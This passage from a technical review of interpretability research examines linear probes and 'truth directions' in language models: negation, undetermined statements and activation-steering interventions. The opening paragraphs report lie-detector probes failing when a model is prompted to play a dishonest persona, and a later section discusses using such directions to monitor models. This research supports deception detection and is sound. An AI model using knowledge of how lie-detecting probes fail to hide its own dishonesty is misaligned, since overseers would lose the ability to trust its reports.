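Other kinds of lie detector also failed once both answers followed the same character's prompt. On Llama, a probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another, which reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe trained on true and false replies to identical prompts barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

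Ying and colleagues found a similar reversal in Llama-3.3-70B, though they did not vary polarity. They put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements, and labeled the true ones as lies because the user expects falsehoods. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one, much as a direction learned from both polarities works for both.

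Von Klinski and colleagues use the opposite convention and count a false statement as a lie whatever role the model is playing. No probe can satisfy both conventions on the same text. The choice between them matters for lie detection, and researchers would still have to make it with better training data.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, but adding it to a statement with no known truth value leaves the truth value unknown. "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" is as undetermined as its affirmative version, because both words are invented. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included such statements in both affirmative and negated form, with 876 of each about cities, 478 affirmative and 522 negated about medicines, and 1,747 affirmative and 1,753 negated about word meanings.

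In the two-direction equation, a statement like this would have τ = 0 and lie at its dataset's mean, halfway between true and false along both t_G and t_P. A probe could recognise it by its intermediate score. To allow for such statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combined TTPD, the mass-mean probe and a classifier based on principal components with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each statement. If the set did not contain exactly one label, they counted the statement as neither true nor false. The probes still often confidently labelled invented statements true or false, so many of these statements can't have been near the midpoint.

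Negation may be one reason. Two invented names have no association with each other, so a model might treat "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as false and its negation as true. The errors would then go in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's main results pool the two, so they don't show whether this happens.

The binary probes also transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Bürger and colleagues had good results on new topics, but they trained on five topics at a time, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained on a single topic keeps all of the truth-related feature specific to that topic, even if its training data balances affirmative and negated statements.

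Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, on every token of the statement and then combines their scores. It transferred better than the binary probes. Its directions for "true" and "false" had an effective rank of 1.93, whereas opposite directions on a single axis would have a rank near 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood span more than one dimension.

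That second dimension isn't necessarily t_P, because adding a third class can also produce one. Suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average undetermined one at (0, −1). The direction to "true" from the midpoint of the other two classes is then (1.5, 0.5), and the corresponding direction to "false" is (−1.5, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8 instead of −1, even though the average true and false statements differ along only one axis.

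## Does the model use the directions that the probes find?

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, but the model may not use this information when it answers. For example, Marks's probe could read an XOR that the model has no obvious use for. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers shift the activations along it while the model runs and measure how much the output changes.

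### Shifting a false statement towards true

Marks and Tegmark ran this test on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Each prompt had two labelled examples about Spanish words, one false and one true, followed by a third statement and "This statement is:". They added a vector θ to the activations over the third statement's last word and full stop if the statement was false, and subtracted θ if it was true.

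The vector θ points along the probe's direction and is scaled so that adding it to the average false activation, μ₋, gives the same probe score as the average true activation, μ₊. For a mass-mean probe, θ is μ₊ − μ₋. For logistic regression, θ is the projection of μ₊ − μ₋ onto the probe's direction, so it is usually shorter than the mass-mean vector and never longer.

The measure is PD, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be its averages over true and false statements with no intervention, and let an asterisk mark the averages after the shift. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

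false to true: NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)
true to false: NIE = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺)

As an invented example, suppose PD averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding θ raises the average for false statements to 0.37. The NIE is then (0.37 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.77. On average, an NIE of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Because the NIE compares averages, 0.5 could mean that half the answers switched or that all of them moved halfway.

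Each cell below gives the false-to-true effect, then the true-to-false effect.

| Training set | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| cities + neg_cities | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| larger_than | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
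| larger_than + smaller_than | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

A probe's accuracy predicted these effects poorly. In the 13B model, the logistic regression probe trained on both kinds of number comparison was over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but shifting activations along its direction produced NIEs of only 0.07 and 0.13. The mass-mean direction for likely text did worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, yet its NIEs were 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish statements, though they list the result as an open question.

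With the four true/false training sets, mass-mean directions had a larger effect than logistic regression directions in 14 of 16 comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from the length of the intervention vector θ. For a logistic regression direction at 80 degrees to μ₊ − μ₋, θ is 17% as long as the mass-mean vector, so the intervention is much weaker.

### What mixed training changes

Adding negated statements to affirmative training data made probes more accurate and also increased the effect of the mass-mean direction for cities. In the 13B model, the effect rose from 0.77 to 0.85 (false to true) and from 0.90 to 0.97 (true to false). In the 70B model, it rose from 0.58 to 0.81 (false to true) and from 0.89 to 0.95 (true to false).

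Under the two-direction equation, the mass-mean vector from cities is 2(t_G + t_P) and the one from the even mix is 2t_G, plus a feature specific to cities that is the same in both. The two interventions therefore differ by 2t_P. If the model's answers to affirmative statements depended on t_P, leaving it out should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect grew, which suggests that the answers depend mainly on t_G. This evidence is indirect, and Marks and Tegmark give no error bars for the NIEs.

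Number comparisons gave the opposite result in the 13B model. Adding smaller_than to the larger_than training set lowered the effects from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising because the mixed set had made the probes more accurate on the same Spanish statements.

The length of θ might explain this too. In the 13B model, the mean differences of the two sets point in opposite directions, so they largely cancel and leave a short vector. This doesn't happen in the 70B model, where adding smaller_than hardly changed the effects (0.67 to 0.66 and 1.01 to 1.03). Rescaling the vectors to equal length would test this explanation.

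### Affirmative test statements

Marks and Tegmark made all of these interventions on affirmative statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." They used the negated version of the same dataset only to test the accuracy of probes. Their results therefore show that a direction learned partly from negated statements affects the model's answers to affirmative statements, but they don't show whether it affects answers to negated ones.

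A model with one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones could have given the same results. The vector 2t_G is the sum of t_A and t_N, so adding it to a false affirmative statement also moves the activation along t_A.

A direction can change the model's answer without being what normally determines it. In the earlier patching experiments, LLaMA-2-70B gathered information about statements on cities at the full stop, but not about Spanish statements. Adding θ at the full stop of Spanish statements still changed its answers. One way to test whether the model needs a direction is to remove it from the activations and see whether the answers get worse.

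### Truth cones

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) tested both adding and removing directions. They asked five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No" to factual statements. They then optimized sets of one to five perpendicular vectors so that adding a vector would turn answers to false statements into "Yes", removing it would turn answers to true statements into "No", and the model's responses to unrelated instructions would stay the same.

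To remove a direction r of length one from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

They did this at every layer and token. A set of vectors counts as a truth cone if mixtures of them with no negative weights also work, so they tested 64 random mixtures from each set. They report how often the intervention made the model give a wrong answer to a statement it had answered correctly.

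| Model | 1 vector | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that several independent directions affect truthful answers, at least in the larger models. However, their datasets cover cities, chemical symbols and animal classes, and include no negated versions. A cone fitted to affirmative statements could contain t_P as well as t_G, and t_P would push some answers to negated statements the wrong way.

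The vectors may also track agreement more than truth, since the search selected for any vector that switched the model's answer between "Yes" and "No". The interventions worked best at the last token, 60% to 75% of the way through the layers, where the model may already be computing its answer. Yu and colleagues found that using other answer words, such as "true" and "false", made little difference. When they allowed any output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors aren't tied to English words, but they could still represent agreement. Asking the model whether each statement is false would separate the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

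It is also unclear whether the extra vectors are new features of truth. Yu and colleagues point out that all but one of the vectors in each set are perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, with cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values this small probably come from how the search built the vectors.

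### Moving a premise

An intervention can also test whether the truth of one sentence affects how the model represents the next. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues did this with science questions in Llama-2-13b in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which predates the eigenvector method. The prompt states a premise, such as "The statement 'Fog is made of water droplets' is correct", and then proposes an answer to a question about fog.

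Shifting the activations for "correct" and the full stop after it towards false, in layers 8 to 14, changed the probability that a probe along the same direction assigned to the proposed answer. Answers that the premise supports became less probable, and answers that it contradicts became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

Unlike Marks and Tegmark, Schouten and colleagues gave all the shift vectors the same length. Logistic regression still had a smaller effect than mass-mean probing, so length doesn't explain all of the difference. However, they measured the effect on a probe's score, not on the model's answer.

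They also moved negated premises, in the opposite direction, but their conclusions are based on the affirmed ones. They negated a premise by replacing "correct" with "incorrect" at the end of the sentence, without adding "not" to the statement itself. The model may treat a verdict on a quoted sentence differently from a statement that contains "not", such as "Fog is not made of water droplets."

### Truth directions that work in some settings

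Two of the 2026 studies report mixed results for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, steering along mass-mean truth vectors switched the True or False label in almost all cases for LLaMA, Mistral and SmolLM, but less reliably for Qwen. These results are for the layer and steering strength that switched the most labels. The study compared statements with and without context, so it doesn't test polarity.

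Ying and colleagues compared directions specific to one kind of truth with general directions that work across kinds. Steering along most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, while steering along the general ones made it slightly less truthful (by 0.07 on average on their measure). They suggest that general directions may be enough for monitoring a model but that steering needs specific ones. t_G might likewise be enough for monitoring but not for steering, since it was fitted to work across topics. But working across topics is different from working across kinds of truth, and the experiment doesn't compare affirmative with negated statements.

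*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on negated sentences, but it tests polarity instead of truth. It studies six instruction-tuned models translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The direction it tests is the average difference between 150 negated sentences and their affirmative versions. For English sentences, adding this direction during translation inserted a negation in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and subtracting it removed the negation in 77% to 95%. Random directions almost never had either effect.

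The direction also captures more than a negating word. In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with an antonym or a prefix, as in "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, so the models do use a polarity direction when translating. But a model can't know whether a sentence such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" is true, so the experiment can't show how models combine polarity and facts when judging truth.

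### Shifting t_G and t_P separately

Bürger and colleagues listed interventions in the plane spanned by t_G and t_P as future work. The most useful version would shift the activations of negated statements along one direction at a time. Adding t_G should push the answer towards TRUE, and adding t_P should push it towards FALSE.

The false statement "Paris is not in France" has the approximate activation μ_N − t_G + t_P. Adding 2t_G reverses the sign of the t_G term, and subtracting 2t_P reverses the sign of the t_P term. The expected answers depend on what the model uses:

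| What the answer depends on | No shift | Add 2t_G | Subtract 2t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_G | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| t_P and polarity | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE |
| t_P alone, ignoring "not" | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
| t_N, a separate direction for negated statements | FALSE | about halfway to TRUE | about halfway to TRUE |

The last row assumes that t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long. The same test on affirmative statements would not distinguish the second row from the third, because those statements do not contain "not".

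The model may use different directions at different depths, so the experiment would need to cover many layers. In an early layer, the model may not yet have combined the core proposition with "not". If so, shifting the activations along t_P should change the model's answer. In later layers, once the model has computed the truth of the whole statement, shifting them along t_G should matter more. Researchers could also shift the activations along t_P in an early layer and measure the change along t_G a few layers later. If the change along t_G had the opposite sign to the shift on negated statements and the same sign on affirmative ones, that would be good evidence that the model computes truth from the core proposition.

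A null result would be harder to interpret. The model can still read the original words through attention, so shifting the activations at the full stop might have no effect even if the model uses the same direction elsewhere. In Apertus, for example, fine-tuning improved answers to negated statements mainly by changing activations after the statement, so the experiment should shift those too.

The model must also answer negated statements well to begin with. Some base models don't, and their PD⁺ − PD⁻ for negated statements may be close to zero or even negative. Dividing by this difference would produce a meaningless NIE.

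The experiment also needs controls for the general disturbance that any large shift causes. One control is to shift by a random vector of the same length. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed another, which compares a shift's effect on the probability of the correct tokens with its effect on the probability of random tokens.
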